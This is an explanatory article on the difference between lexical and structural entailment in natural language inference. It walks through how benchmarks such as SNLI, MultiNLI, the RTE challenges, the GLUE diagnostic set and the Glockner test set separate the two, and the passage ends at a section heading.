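# Lexical and structural entailment in natural language inference: how models are tested on each

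## What lexical and structural entailment are

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the question open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and there may not be a stick.

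A lexical entailment holds because of a relation between words. For example, "The judge paid the violinist" entails "The judge paid the musician" because a violinist is a musician. A structural entailment holds because of how the sentence is built, whichever content words fill it. "The judge paid the violinist" also entails "The violinist was paid by the judge", and a reader who had never seen the word "violinist" could draw that conclusion just as safely.

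NLI grew out of a series of competitions in "recognizing textual entailment" (RTE) that began in 2005. The fourth competition, in 2008, introduced the three-label version of the task, and large datasets later made it the standard (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*).

### Entailment as annotators apply it

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when it is impossible for the premise to be true and the hypothesis false. NLI labels come from people, who judge by a different standard. Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that the logical definition is both too broad and too narrow for this purpose. It is too broad because a self-contradictory premise entails everything. A text that both asserted and denied that Oswego is New York's capital would entail that El Paso is the capital of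 Texas. The definition is too narrow because it excludes inferences that any reader would make. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail "There are Algerians in France", but logically it doesn't, because Paris could have been in another country. People also conclude from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived.

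The RTE competitions therefore used a looser definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats: a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Korman and colleagues tighten this definition by requiring that the reader be justified in the inference and draw it from what the text asserts. Otherwise, "All your base are belong to us" would entail that its author is not a native speaker of English.

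Projects differ in how probable an inference must be to count as entailment. Under the guidelines of the first RTE competition, reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a very probable inference counts as true even when it is not certain. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asks its annotators whether the hypothesis is "definitely true", and the Hebrew guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) state that "sounds likely" is not entailment. Two datasets can therefore label the same pair differently without either label being a mistake.

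Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the whole practice "entailment by democracy" and warn that, because people commit systematic fallacies, a model could score well by reproducing them. This is less of a concern for the sentences about the judge and the violinist. A violinist is a musician, and an active sentence entails its passive, on both the strict and the loose standard. A test made up of such pairs avoids most of the problem.

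### The usual training sets

Most of the classifiers in later sections were trained on one of two collections. Bowman and colleagues' Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Four more people then labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the corpus, and the majority vote became the "gold" label. All five people, including the original writer, agreed on 58.3% of those pairs. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was lowest for neutral at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

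Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) in much the same way. Its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so researchers can also test a model on genres it was not trained on. Williams and colleagues wanted more variety because the captions in SNLI describe concrete scenes, and belief, tense and words like "should" are so rare in that corpus that a model can ignore them and lose almost no accuracy.

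A sentence about a boat that sank in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat that sank in the Atlantic only if both are about the same event. Bowman and colleagues therefore used the captions to establish a convention that both sentences in a pair describe one scene. Even with this convention, the right label can be unclear when two participants trade places. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) discuss the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may also have helped the judge, which is a reason to label the pair neutral. But the premise does suggest that the help went one way, so annotators with a loose notion of contradiction could label the pair a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single label, "non-entailment", which left them with two labels instead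 of three.

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label, even where it is separate, covers both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs whose hypothesis is merely more specific than the premise. For example, the premise "The judge paid the musician" is neutral towards the hypothesis "The judge paid the violinist" because the hypothesis is more specific. The same premise would also be neutral towards a sentence about the weather, because the topics are unrelated.

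### Two kinds of model

BERT is the standard example of a fine-tuned classifier. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a neural network on large amounts of unlabelled text to represent each word using the words on both sides of it. They then added one output layer and trained the network further on examples of a particular task, a step called fine-tuning. For NLI, the network takes the premise and hypothesis as one string with a separator between them, and the output layer converts the network's vector for the pair into a score for each label. BERT labelled 86.7% of MultiNLI examples correctly, 4.6 points more than any earlier system.

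A large language model needs no such extra training, because the experimenter can describe the task in a prompt and read the model's answer. For example, a prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines an entailed hypothesis as one that is "most likely true given the premise", defines the other two labels, presents the pair and includes an instruction to answer in one word. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI and MNLI themselves.

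Knowing which kind of model produced a result helps when the result is hard to interpret. A classifier learns what counts as entailment from labelled pairs, including any accidental regularities in them. A prompted model relies on the definition in the prompt and on its training, so some of its apparent errors may come from applying a different definition of "entails" than the test uses.

### The substitution test

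Salvatore, Finger and Hirata (2019) distinguish lexical from structural entailment with two examples in *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation*. "A woman plays with my dog" lexically entails "A person plays with my dog" because "person" is a hypernym, or more general term, for "woman". Replacing "woman" with "parrot" breaks the entailment. "Jenny and Sally play with my dog" structurally entails "Jenny plays with my dog" because of the meaning of "and", so the entailment still holds if the names are changed. They went on to build an artificial dataset of structural contradictions.

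An entailment is structural if the hypothesis still follows from the premise however we replace their content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) with others of the same grammatical type, making the same replacements in both. The word order and the function words, such as "and", "by" or "every", stay the same. If even one choice of words breaks the entailment, it is lexical. Formally, if the premise is P(w₁, …, wₙ) and the hypothesis is H(w₁, …, wₙ), where the w's are all the content words in the pair, the entailment is structural when P entails H for every admissible choice of w₁ to wₙ.

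Logicians define formal validity in nearly the same way. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's example, "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because no reinterpretation of "Tom", "tall" or "thin" could make the premise true and the conclusion false. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. NLI researchers use a slightly broader notion of form that includes grammatical patterns like the passive, for which logic textbooks have no symbol.

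The distinction between lexical and structural entailment predates the datasets used to test models on it. In *Knowledge Representation for Lexical Semantics*, Light and Schubert (1994) called an inference lexically based if it depends on an axiom about a particular noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Their example of a "structural" inference goes from "there are at least three cities with orange juice factories and large train stations" to "there are at least three cities with orange juice factories". This inference doesn't depend on what "orange juice" means, but it fails if "fewer than three" replaces "at least three", so the structure includes the function words.

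Here is the test on the sentences that later sections will use again. The premise each time is "The judge paid the violinist."

| Hypothesis | Does it follow? | With other content words |
|---|---|---|
| The judge paid the musician. | Yes | Fails as soon as "violinist" becomes "plumber" |
| The violinist was paid by the judge. | Yes | Still follows with "nurse", "pilot" and "thanked" |
| The violinist paid the judge. | No | Does not follow with "thanked" or "called", but follows with "married" |

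The first row shows that the test can also identify which words are responsible. Replacing "judge" or "paid" in both sentences preserves the entailment, which depends on "violinist" and "musician". The entailment holds in only one direction, since a judge who paid a musician may have paid a drummer.

In the last row the participants swap roles, which changes the argument structure, or who did what to whom. This counts as non-entailment because the structure alone does not guarantee the conclusion, though particular words still can. *GLUE* (2018) notes that "John married Gary" entails "Gary married John" while "John likes Gary" does not entail "Gary likes John". GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks with a diagnostic set sorted by linguistic phenomenon, and it classes this kind of symmetry as a matter of word meaning. A test built from role swaps therefore has to exclude symmetric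 verbs like "marry" and "meet".

Many ordinary pairs require both kinds of knowledge. For example, "The musician was paid by the judge" also follows from the premise, and seeing this depends on understanding the passive and knowing that a violinist is a musician.

### Relations between words

Four relations account for most of the lexical cases.

- Synonymy, as between "lawyer" and "attorney". The entailment runs in both directions.
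- Hypernymy, as from "violinist" to "musician" or from "dog" to "animal". The narrower word is the hyponym, and in a plain positive sentence the entailment runs from hyponym to hypernym. (Negation can reverse it, which a later section takes up.)
- Exclusion, as between "dog" and "cat", since nothing is both. Opposites such as "affordable" and "unaffordable" belong here too. Exclusion typically yields contradictions.
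- Verb entailment, as from "snore" to "sleep". Snoring is not a kind of sleeping, in the way that lisping is a kind of talking, but nobody can snore without being asleep.

Such relations usually come from WordNet, a lexical database that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues began at Princeton in 1985. It groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms and links these sets. For example, a chain of links connects "dog" to "canine", "carnivore", "mammal" and finally "animal". Princeton has stopped developing WordNet, and a community project now maintains a successor, the Open English Wordnet.

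The *NeuralLog* system (2021) looks up hypernyms and hyponyms in the databases WordNet and ConceptNet and replaces one word with another where the context allows, for example "swim" with "move". WordNet has no entries for function words, so the developers wrote some relations by hand, such as the scale from "all" through "most" and "many" down to "some".

Exclusion is the relation WordNet handles least well. WordNet marks antonyms like "hot" and "cold", and it places "dog" and "wolf" under a common hypernym. But words that share a hypernym don't necessarily exclude each other. For example, "violinist" and "pianist" are kinds of musician, and many people are both.

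### Relations between structures

No database lists the structural relations, because each is a pattern with unlimited instances. Tests most often use the following patterns:

- Active and passive. "The judge paid the violinist" entails "The violinist was paid by the judge", and also the shorter "The violinist was paid".
- Coordination. "The judge and the lawyer slept" entails "The judge slept".
- Relative clauses. "The judge who paid the violinist slept" entails "The judge slept" and "The judge paid the violinist". It does not entail "The violinist slept", although those three words stand next to each other in the premise.
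- Dropped modifiers. "The judge paid the old violinist" entails "The judge paid the violinist".
- Role swaps, where the correct answer is normally non-entailment.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) turns such patterns into test items using templates with slots for interchangeable names. Each premise comes with one hypothesis that follows and a similar one that does not. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". "Liam baked Noah a cake" entails "Liam baked a cake" but not "Liam baked Noah". The names have almost no lexical content, so a correct answer has to come from the grammar.

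Some of these patterns would fail the substitution test if it were applied literally. "Jenny and Sally are a couple" does not entail that Jenny is a couple, so even the inference from "and" depends on the rest of the sentence applying to each person separately. Dropping a modifier is safe with "old" but not with "fake", since a fake surgeon (an example from GLUE) is not a surgeon. In practice, people who write templates choose words for which the inference holds, and "admissible" in the definition's "every admissible choice" has to exclude the others.

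### Cases that resist sorting

Some inferences depend on both lexical and structural knowledge. For example, "The judge bought a violin from the musician" entails "The musician sold a violin to the judge". This entailment is lexical by the substitution test, because the nouns can be changed freely but the verbs can only be replaced by another matched pair, such as "borrow" and "lend". Recognizing the entailment also requires knowledge of argument structure, because one must know both that "buy" and "sell" describe the same kind of event and that the subject of "buy" appears after "to" in the sentence with "sell".

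"The judge killed the violinist" entails "The violinist died", but a program that only replaced "killed" with "died" would produce "The judge died the violinist". Light and Schubert handle a similar verb, "enter", with the axiom that if x enters y, then in the resulting state x is contained in y. From "the boxcar entered the factory", the system can infer that the boxcar is in the factory. A matching axiom for "kill" would be that if x kills y, then y is dead afterwards. The inference is lexical by their definition because the axiom is about one verb, and the variables x and y identify which participant dies.

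"Ann broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Ann broke". This inference resembles a structural pattern such as the passive because it adds no new content word, but it also depends on the verb. "The vase dusted" is hardly English, and "Ann ate the soup" can be shortened to "Ann ate", with Ann still the subject. *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* (2018) describes the pattern as the causative–inchoative alternation, in which the thing that changes is the object of one sentence and the subject of the other. The pattern applies to a class of verbs that includes "break" and "drop", rather than to a single word or to English as a whole. GLUE lists the same example, with Jake in place of Ann, under predicate-argument structure, while *Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2014) puts causatives in an intermediate class called "lexical-syntactic".

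Entailment can also depend on a verb that takes a whole clause. "The judge knew that the violinist slept" entails "The violinist slept", while "The judge believed that the violinist slept" does not. The two premises have the same structure, so the difference comes from the verb. With some verbs like "know", the clause follows even when the verb is negated. According to GLUE, "I recognize that X" and "I did not recognize that X" both entail X. GLUE counts all this as lexical semantics, but McCoy and colleagues include "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" in a test of whether models rely on faulty rules about syntax. Both choices are defensible, because a model must find the embedded clause before it can apply the verb's meaning.

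The line between word meaning and world knowledge is no clearer. Cabrio and Magnini list geographical knowledge among the lexical phenomena, while GLUE classifies the inference from "hikes around Mt. Fuji" to "hikes in Japan" as world knowledge. Light and Schubert take no position on whether a formal line exists. When two annotators with linguistic training applied Cabrio and Magnini's categories to 90 RTE pairs, they listed exactly the same phenomena for 58 of them.

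The distinction is still useful because there are many clear cases in which an experimenter can vary one without the other. For example, they can replace "violinist" with "musician" without changing the sentence's structure, or swap "judge" and "violinist" without changing its vocabulary. If a model handles one change but fails on the other, it has a more specific problem than its overall accuracy would show.

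Lexical and structural knowledge also generalise differently. Lexical facts mostly have to be learned one at a time, so learning that violinists are musicians doesn't teach a model that roses are flowers. But a model that has mastered the passive should be able to apply it to a newly learned verb. A lexical test therefore needs many different word pairs, while a structural test can use just a few patterns, as long as it fills each with many different words.

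## How much of an ordinary benchmark depends on words and how much on structure

The most direct way to separate lexical from structural entailment is to label what each pair in an existing benchmark requires. Researchers first did this with the data from the 2005 RTE competition, organized by the European research network PASCAL.

According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), annotators collected the text pairs from seven applications, including question answering, information extraction and machine translation. For example, a program that searches the news for killings of civilians should recognize that "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian". A second annotator then judged each pair without seeing where it came from. The organizers discarded the 20% of pairs on which the two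 disagreed and another 13% that looked controversial. This left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half of them entailments.

The annotators also tried to stop word overlap from giving away the answer, and they overcorrected. Among pairs whose sentences share nearly all their words, non-entailments outnumber entailments. (MultiNLI has the opposite imbalance, which a later section covers.)

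Sixteen groups entered systems, and most scored between 50% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the best results came from simple word matching, and five groups used logical provers without scoring clearly higher. These scores don't show whether the pairs required little syntax or the systems used syntax badly, so people had to read the pairs to find out.

### What an ideal parser could settle

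In the same proceedings, Vanderwende, Coughlin and Dolan asked how many of the 800 test pairs a perfect parser could settle. A parser is a program that recovers a sentence's grammatical structure. For each pair, two linguists decided whether syntax alone would show that the hypothesis follows, show that it doesn't, or not be enough to tell. They defined syntax broadly to include argument structure, patterns like the passive, and pronouns that refer to something in the same sentence. They also noted where a general-purpose thesaurus would help.

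| | Syntax alone | Syntax and a thesaurus |
|---|---|---|
| Settled as entailment | 78 | 147 |
| Settled as non-entailment | 217 | 244 |
| Not settled | 505 | 409 |

Syntax alone was therefore enough to decide 37% of the pairs, and syntax with a thesaurus was enough for 49%. *Microsoft Research at RTE-2*, a later paper by Vanderwende, Menezes and Snow, revises these figures to 34% and 48%, which is too small a change to affect the conclusion. It adds that a system with a thesaurus and a perfect parser could reach 74% accuracy by guessing on the remaining pairs.

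Syntax is most useful in two of the pairs, which share a text reporting that Latvia "defeated World Cup semifinalist Turkey". The hypothesis "Turkey is defeated by Latvia" follows from the text, but "Latvia is defeated by Turkey" does not. The two hypotheses contain the same words, so only their structure can explain the different labels.

With the thesaurus, the linguists could confirm nearly twice as many entailments (147, up from 78) but could identify only 27 more non-entailments. This makes sense because confirming an entailment means accounting for every part of the hypothesis, including any words that aren't in the text, while a single part that doesn't fit is often enough to reject one.

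The count of non-entailments is the less reliable half of the table. The linguists agreed on 72% of the pairs before discussing them, and 60% of their disagreements were about whether syntax showed a non-entailment or was not enough to decide. In some pairs the hypothesis clearly violates the structure of the text, as in the pair about Latvia and Turkey, while in others the two sentences just have no structure in common. For example, a text about an ambulance crew who found a kidnapped baby came with the hypothesis "A baby girl bought an ambulance at a Melbourne shopping mall." People reject this at once, but the linguists were unsure whether a program could detect the absence of shared structure.

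Vanderwende and colleagues built a system that looked for structural mismatches, but it fell well short of the ideal, scoring 60% on the next year's test set. One of its rules rejected a hypothesis that gave a noun a different role from the one it had in the text. The rule correctly rejected "Aristide kills Prime Minister Robert Malval" where the text said that "Aristide killed a conference called by Prime Minister Robert Malval". But on the new test set, it was right only 62.5% of the time when it found a mismatched subject and 37.5% of the time when it found a mismatched object. Some errors came from the parser, and others came from phrases that mean the same thing but assign roles differently, such as "the backpack was loaded with pipes" and "the backpack contained pipes".

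### Matching words, then matching relations

In *Definition and Analysis of Intermediate Entailment Levels*, Bar-Haim, Szpektor and Glickman (2005) defined two idealized systems and worked out by hand what each would answer. This let them measure how much of a benchmark could be solved from words alone, which the Microsoft linguists did not do.

At the lexical level, each sentence is an unordered collection of content words, and function words don't count. The system accepts a hypothesis if every word in it has a match in the text. A match can be the same word or one that a chain of the following steps can reach:

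- a change of word form, as from "acquisition" to "acquire"
- a synonym, a hypernym, or a step from part to whole, as from "executive" to "company"
- a piece of knowledge about particular words, for example that the Taliban is an organization or that killing someone means that they die.

At the lexical-syntactic level, each sentence is a set of grammatical relations, such as "judge" being the subject of "paid". The system accepts a hypothesis if the text contains every relation in the hypothesis. The system can still use all the word-level steps. It can also apply syntactic transformations such as active to passive, replace a pronoun with the name it refers to, and use paraphrases that change words and structure together, such as "X took in Y" to "Y joined X".

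"Lexical" here refers to a way of matching sentences, which is different from the reason an entailment holds. The lexical level accepts many structural entailments too, because it ignores structure altogether. This is how the two levels would treat the judge and the violinist, with "The judge paid the violinist" as the text:

| Hypothesis | Lexical level | Lexical-syntactic level | Does it follow? |
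|---|---|---|---|
| The judge paid the musician. | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| The violinist was paid by the judge. | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| The violinist paid the judge. | Accepts | Rejects | No |

The real data contains the same kind of error. One text is "Coyote shot after biting girl in Vanier Park", and its hypothesis is "Girl shot in park". "Girl", "shot" and "park" all appear in the text, so the lexical level accepts the pair. The lexical-syntactic level rejects it because in the text the coyote is the object of "shot" and the girl is the object of "biting".

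Bar-Haim and colleagues drew 240 pairs from the RTE test set, 60 from each of four applications. Of these pairs, 118 were entailments and 122 were not. Two of the researchers labelled every pair at both levels. They agreed on 89.6% of the pairs at the lexical level (kappa 0.78) and 88.8% at the lexical-syntactic level (kappa 0.73), and settled the rest by discussion. The team then scored the labels at each level as if a system had produced them. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted pairs that are entailments, and recall is the share of entailments that the system accepts.

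| | Lexical level | Lexical-syntactic level |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments accepted (of 118) | 52 | 59 |
| Non-entailments accepted (of 122) | 36 | 10 |
| Precision | 59% | 86% |
| Recall | 44% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 71% |

Adding syntax reduced the false positives from 36 to 10 but added only seven correct acceptances. The definitions explain most of this. A relation in the hypothesis can match only if its words do, so syntax by itself can remove acceptances but not add any. It removed 29 false positives, including the one about the coyote, and 14 correct acceptances where the words matched but the relations did not.

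The new acceptances came mainly from paraphrases, which exist only at the second level. For example, one text mentions that the EU "took in 10 new members", and the hypothesis is "New members joined the EU". No word in the text entails "joined", so the lexical level rejects the pair, but the second level accepts it as a paraphrase. The second level gained 21 correct acceptances in this way and only three new false positives.

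The size of the improvement also depends on the data. The annotators had favoured non-entailments among pairs with high word overlap, so this test set was unusually difficult for word matching. In a benchmark where overlapping sentences are mostly entailments, word matching would make fewer errors for syntax to correct, even if the language were no simpler.

The ideal lexical system's accuracy of 58% is almost the same as the 58.6% that the best purely lexical entry had scored in the competition, so a better dictionary would probably not have helped such systems much. The ideal lexical-syntactic system's accuracy of 71% is close to the 74% that the Microsoft group had estimated by a different method.

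Of the 118 entailments, 45 were not recognized at either level. In one, the text gives the German party SPD 21.5% of the vote and the opposition 44.5%, and the hypothesis is that the opposition defeated the SPD. Recognizing this entailment requires comparing the two numbers and knowing something about elections.

One annotator also recorded which steps each of the 118 entailments required:

| Step | Share of entailments that require it |
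|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 31.3% |
| Syntactic transformation | 18.6% |
| Synonym | 16.1% |
| Change of word form | 13.5% |
| Knowledge about particular words | 10.1% |
| Coreference (two expressions for one thing) | 8.4% |
| Hypernym | 5.9% |
| Part to whole | 0.8% |

Hypernyms are the standard example of lexical entailment, but only seven of the 118 pairs needed one. When Vanderwende and colleagues let their system match hyponyms, its accuracy on the training data fell, so they left the feature out. The most common step was the paraphrase, which combines lexical and structural knowledge and so is not purely one or the other.

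### Rewriting pairs so that only one phenomenon remains

Labels like these describe a pair but do not take it apart. In 2010, Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues, in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, broke up existing RTE pairs into new ones that each involve a single phenomenon. In one of the originals, the text begins "British writer Doris Lessing, recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature", and the hypothesis is "Doris Lessing won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2007." They derived four pairs from it:

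1. "The 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2007". This is syntactic.
2. The phrase between the commas becomes a sentence of its own, "Doris Lessing is the recipient". This is syntactic too.
3. "Recipient of" becomes "received", which replaces a noun with a related verb.
4. "Received" becomes "won", which the annotators counted as a synonym.

Each step follows a general rule that applies only under a certain condition. For example, "X, Y" can become "Y is X" if the two phrases are in apposition, meaning they stand side by side and name the same thing. The last step uses the output of the third step as its premise, instead of the original text, because it needs the verb from that step.

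A contradiction can contain steps that preserve the truth as well as the one that breaks it. In one pair, Felipe Calderon is Mexico's "new president" in the text and the "outgoing President of Mexico" in the hypothesis. Two of the three steps between these phrases are changes of structure that preserve the truth, and the third, replacing "new" with "outgoing", creates the contradiction. This breakdown is more informative than the original label, which doesn't show whether a system that gets the pair wrong has misread the grammar or missed the opposition between the two words.

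The 90 original pairs yielded 206 single-phenomenon pairs. Of these, 32 were lexical, 44 syntactic and 18 a mixture of the two. Another 44 concerned discourse, mostly coreference, and the largest group involved general reasoning and background knowledge. Only five pairs tested hypernyms and six tested the passive. Annotators decomposed about four original pairs an hour, so the full dataset of 1,200 pairs would take one person about two and a half months.

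The bigger problem was a shortage of non-entailments. Of the 206 pairs, 158 were entailments, including every pair in the mixed group. One cause was that 19 of the 30 neutral original pairs yielded no new pairs, because their hypotheses contained information unrelated to the text. Bentivogli and colleagues tried to create more non-entailments by reversing valid rules, turning "Mangroves are a kind of tree" into "Trees are a kind of mangrove". Their annotators found this difficult and often disagreed about the results.

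A high score means little on a test set with too few non-entailments. Cabrio and Magnini (2010), in *Toward Qualitative Evaluation of Textual Entailment Systems*, ran several systems on 60 original pairs and on the 167 single-phenomenon pairs derived from them. A baseline that only counted shared words scored 77% on the single-phenomenon pairs but 38% on the originals. It did well on the single-phenomenon pairs because the two sentences in each pair were nearly identical and the answer was usually "entailment".

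EDITS, a system that counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, scored 80.8% on the single-phenomenon pairs. But 135 of the 167 pairs were entailments, so a program that always answered "entailment" would have scored the same. EDITS labelled 93.3% of the entailments and 25% of the contradictions correctly. VENSES, a system with more linguistic rules, labelled 45.9% of the entailments and 81.2% of the contradictions correctly. On the original pairs, EDITS scored 58.3% and VENSES scored 60%.

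To test whether systems could combine the individual steps, Cabrio and Magnini divided accuracy on the original pairs by accuracy on the single-phenomenon pairs. A ratio of 1 would mean that success on the parts carries over to the whole. EDITS had a ratio of 0.72. Either a failure to combine steps or a habit of answering "entailment" could lower the ratio, so they also calculated it separately for entailments and contradictions. The two ratios were far apart for EDITS (0.88 and 1.38), which points to the habit, and closer for VENSES (1.08 and 0.92).

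### The GLUE diagnostic set

The diagnostic set in *GLUE* is a larger and more varied labelled collection. Its developers took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, and edited each one slightly to create a pair that demonstrates a chosen phenomenon. They labelled every pair in both directions, producing about 1,100 examples, of which 42% are entailments, 35% neutral and 23% contradictions.

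Each example has tags from one or more of four categories: lexical semantics, predicate-argument structure, logic and knowledge. Lexical semantics covers relations between words, negative prefixes, names, quantifier words like "most", and verbs like "know". Predicate-argument structure includes the passive, relative clauses, coordination and different ways of arranging a verb's subject and objects.

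Because the three labels are not equally common, the developers did not use accuracy. They chose R₃, a three-label version of the Matthews correlation coefficient:

R₃ = (N·c − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((N² − Σ pₖ²)(N² − Σ tₖ²))

N is the number of examples, and c is the number the model labels correctly. For each label k, pₖ is how often the model chooses it and tₖ is how often it is the right answer. The subtraction in the numerator removes the matches expected by chance, given how often the model uses each label. A perfect model scores 1, and uninformed guessing scores about 0. A model that always answered "entailment" would have an accuracy of 42% but an R₃ of 0.

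The first systems tested on the set predate BERT, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. With R₃ multiplied by 100, the best system scored 28 overall, with 30 on lexical semantics, 35 on predicate-argument structure, 23 on logic and 14 on knowledge. A baseline that averaged word vectors, which ignores word order, scored 9 overall. Six NLP researchers who labelled a sample of 100 examples averaged 80.

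The best system's higher score on structure (35, against 30 on words) may not mean that it understood structure better. *GLUE* warns against comparing categories because the choice of examples in each was somewhat arbitrary and one category may contain harder examples than another. The mix of labels also differs, with contradictions making up 27% of the lexical examples but only 14% of the structural ones. It is safer to use the scores to compare different models on the same category.

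Diagnostic sets are even harder to compare, because no two divide up the phenomena in quite the same way. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed such sets in English, Arabic and other languages and found no standard list of phenomena and no agreed names for the categories. For instance, the Chinese benchmark CLUE has nine broad categories with no subdivisions, while the Arabic benchmark ALUE follows GLUE's scheme but gives quantification its own category.

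The share of a benchmark that counts as depending on structure can change noticeably with how coreference is classified, even when the sentences stay the same. Bar-Haim and colleagues place coreference at the lexical-syntactic level, GLUE places it under predicate-argument structure, and Bentivogli and colleagues place it under discourse, where it accounts for 24 of their 206 pairs.

### One pair, several abilities

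Even with an agreed set of categories, a tag would show only that an example involves some ability, and the example may require others as well. The 60 originals that Cabrio and Magnini used contained 2.8 phenomena on average. GLUE's four categories have 1,440 entries in total for about 1,100 examples, so many examples count towards more than one category.

One GLUE example pairs "The timing of the meeting has not been set" with a sentence in which "considered" replaces "set". The pair is tagged for lexical entailment because setting a time involves considering it. But the "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so the sentence with "considered" entails the one with "set". A model that handled the relation between the two words correctly but ignored the "not" would get the answer wrong, which would lower its lexical semantics score.

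Suppose that a model must get three steps right to label a pair correctly, that it gets each step right 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It will label about 73% of the pairs correctly (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If all the pairs are tagged "passive", the model will seem worse at passives than it is.

In Cabrio and Magnini's results, EDITS scored 47.8% on original pairs tagged with at least one lexical phenomenon and 75% on pairs that isolated a lexical phenomenon. For syntactic phenomena, VENSES scored 62% on the tagged original pairs and 51.3% on the isolated pairs. Some of this reflects the larger share of entailments among the isolated pairs, which helped EDITS and hurt VENSES. Still, a system's score on original pairs tagged with a phenomenon can evidently overstate or understate how well it handles that phenomenon.

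A model can also get a tagged example right without the ability the tag names. The early systems did well on GLUE's examples of universal quantification, where the best scored 85, but the developers found that a model could often answer correctly just by detecting a word such as "all".

*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* distinguishes test corpora, which sample natural text, from test suites, which people write to control what each item tests. A corpus shows how often an ability matters in practice. In the RTE data, paraphrase and background knowledge mattered far more than hypernyms or the passive, but the data's five hypernym pairs and six passives are too few to measure how well a model handles either. A test suite can contain thousands of each, with as many non-entailments as entailments, and can keep the rest of the sentence the same.

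## Test sets that change one word and keep the sentence fixed

The simplest way to test lexical entailment is to copy a sentence and replace one word. The original is the premise, the edited copy is the hypothesis, and the relation between the two words determines the label. For example, if the premise is "The judge paid the old violinist", replacing "violinist" with its hypernym "musician" gives an entailment, and replacing "old" with "young" gives a contradiction. If the premise has "musician" and the hypothesis has "violinist", the pair is neutral.

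The two sentences in each pair have the same grammar, almost the same length, and all but one word in common, whatever the label. Grammar, length and word overlap therefore can't explain why a model gets one pair right and another wrong. If the experimenters use only words from the model's training data, they can also rule out unfamiliar vocabulary. The main thing that still varies is the relation between the two words that differ.

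These test sets don't require a model to use the rest of the sentence. A program that compared only "old" with "young" would get that pair right. A high score therefore shows that a model can identify how words are related, but not that it can apply those relations in a sentence where, for example, a "not" reverses the entailment (a later section covers this case).

### The Glockner test set

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word in each, or occasionally a short phrase such as "electric guitar". They used synonyms and hypernyms to create entailments, and antonyms or mutually exclusive words, such as the names of two colours or two countries, to create contradictions. A few neutral pairs arose unintentionally, for example when "champagne" replaced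 "wine".

Most of the replacement words came from websites for learners of English, and some antonyms came from WordNet. All of them occur in SNLI's training data, though "Portugal" appears in only one training example and "man" in 248,051. The researchers paired countries and nationalities that are close in geography or culture, such as Japan and China. Automatic replacement can produce nonsense, such as "Michael Syria" from "Michael Jordan", so the researchers discarded a sentence if the new word and its neighbour occurred together fewer than 10 times in Wikipedia.

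Three crowd workers then checked each pair by answering three yes/no questions:

1. Do the sentences describe the same event? If not, the pair is a contradiction.
2. Does the hypothesis add information? If it does, the pair is neutral, and otherwise it is an entailment.
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical? A single "yes" removed the pair.

This left 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. The workers agreed more about the entailments (kappa 0.90) than about the contradictions (0.61), many of which depend on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe one scene. A man holding a saxophone could also be holding an electric guitar, so calling the pair a contradiction means assuming that the caption would have mentioned both. Even so, Glockner and colleagues estimated that people would get 94.1% of the pairs right, compared with 87.7%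 on SNLI's test set.

### What the 2018 models scored

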